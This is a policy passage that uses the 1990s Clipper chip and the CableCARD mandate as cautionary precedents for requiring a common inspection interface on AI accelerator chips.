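The Clipper chip is often cited as a warning against government access to private hardware. The US National Security Agency developed it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The government didn't make Clipper compulsory, but encouraged its use by buying thousands of Clipper phones and offering easier export licences. Even so, only one commercial phone used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

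In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in Clipper that let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. Clipper attached a data field to each call so that the government could recover the key, and protected this field with a 16-bit check value. A user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The center mistakenly says that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor.

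Clipper had two problems that a secure processor should avoid. Its encryption algorithm was secret, so outsiders couldn't examine it fully, and both key holders were part of the same government. Clipper also gives reason to doubt that easier exports would motivate chipmakers, since a chipmaker gains nothing from permission to sell a product that foreign customers don't want. Those customers would first have to trust the secure processor's design.

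CableCARD is a closer match to the interface itself because, as with a secure processor, one company's security hardware had to work inside another company's product. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to create a competitive market for cable television boxes, which most customers rented from their cable company. The industry developed a small card that held the cable company's security functions and fit into another maker's box or television.

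The cards worked, but few people used them in devices they had bought themselves. By the mid-2010s, the largest cable companies had supplied about 600,000 cards for customers' own devices and more than 50 million in the boxes they rented out. Customers often had trouble with installation, and many of their devices couldn't order programmes on demand. When cable companies introduced a new way to deliver channels, those devices needed another adapter. The companies controlled the network and earned money from their own boxes, so they had little reason to make the alternatives attractive.

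Most of the 50 million CableCARDs existed because of an FCC rule that took effect in 2007. It required cable companies to use separate security hardware in their own new boxes too, so that they would face any problems their competitors had with it. The companies complained about the cost, and Congress ended the requirement in 2015. The FCC dropped most of the remaining CableCARD rules in 2020.

A mandate for secure processors could fail in the same way. Nvidia might provide a basic interface for inspectors while keeping the best data and newest features for Fleet Intelligence. To prevent this, a law could require chipmakers to use the common interface for their own tracking and attestation, and to support it on each new generation of accelerators before exporting those chips.
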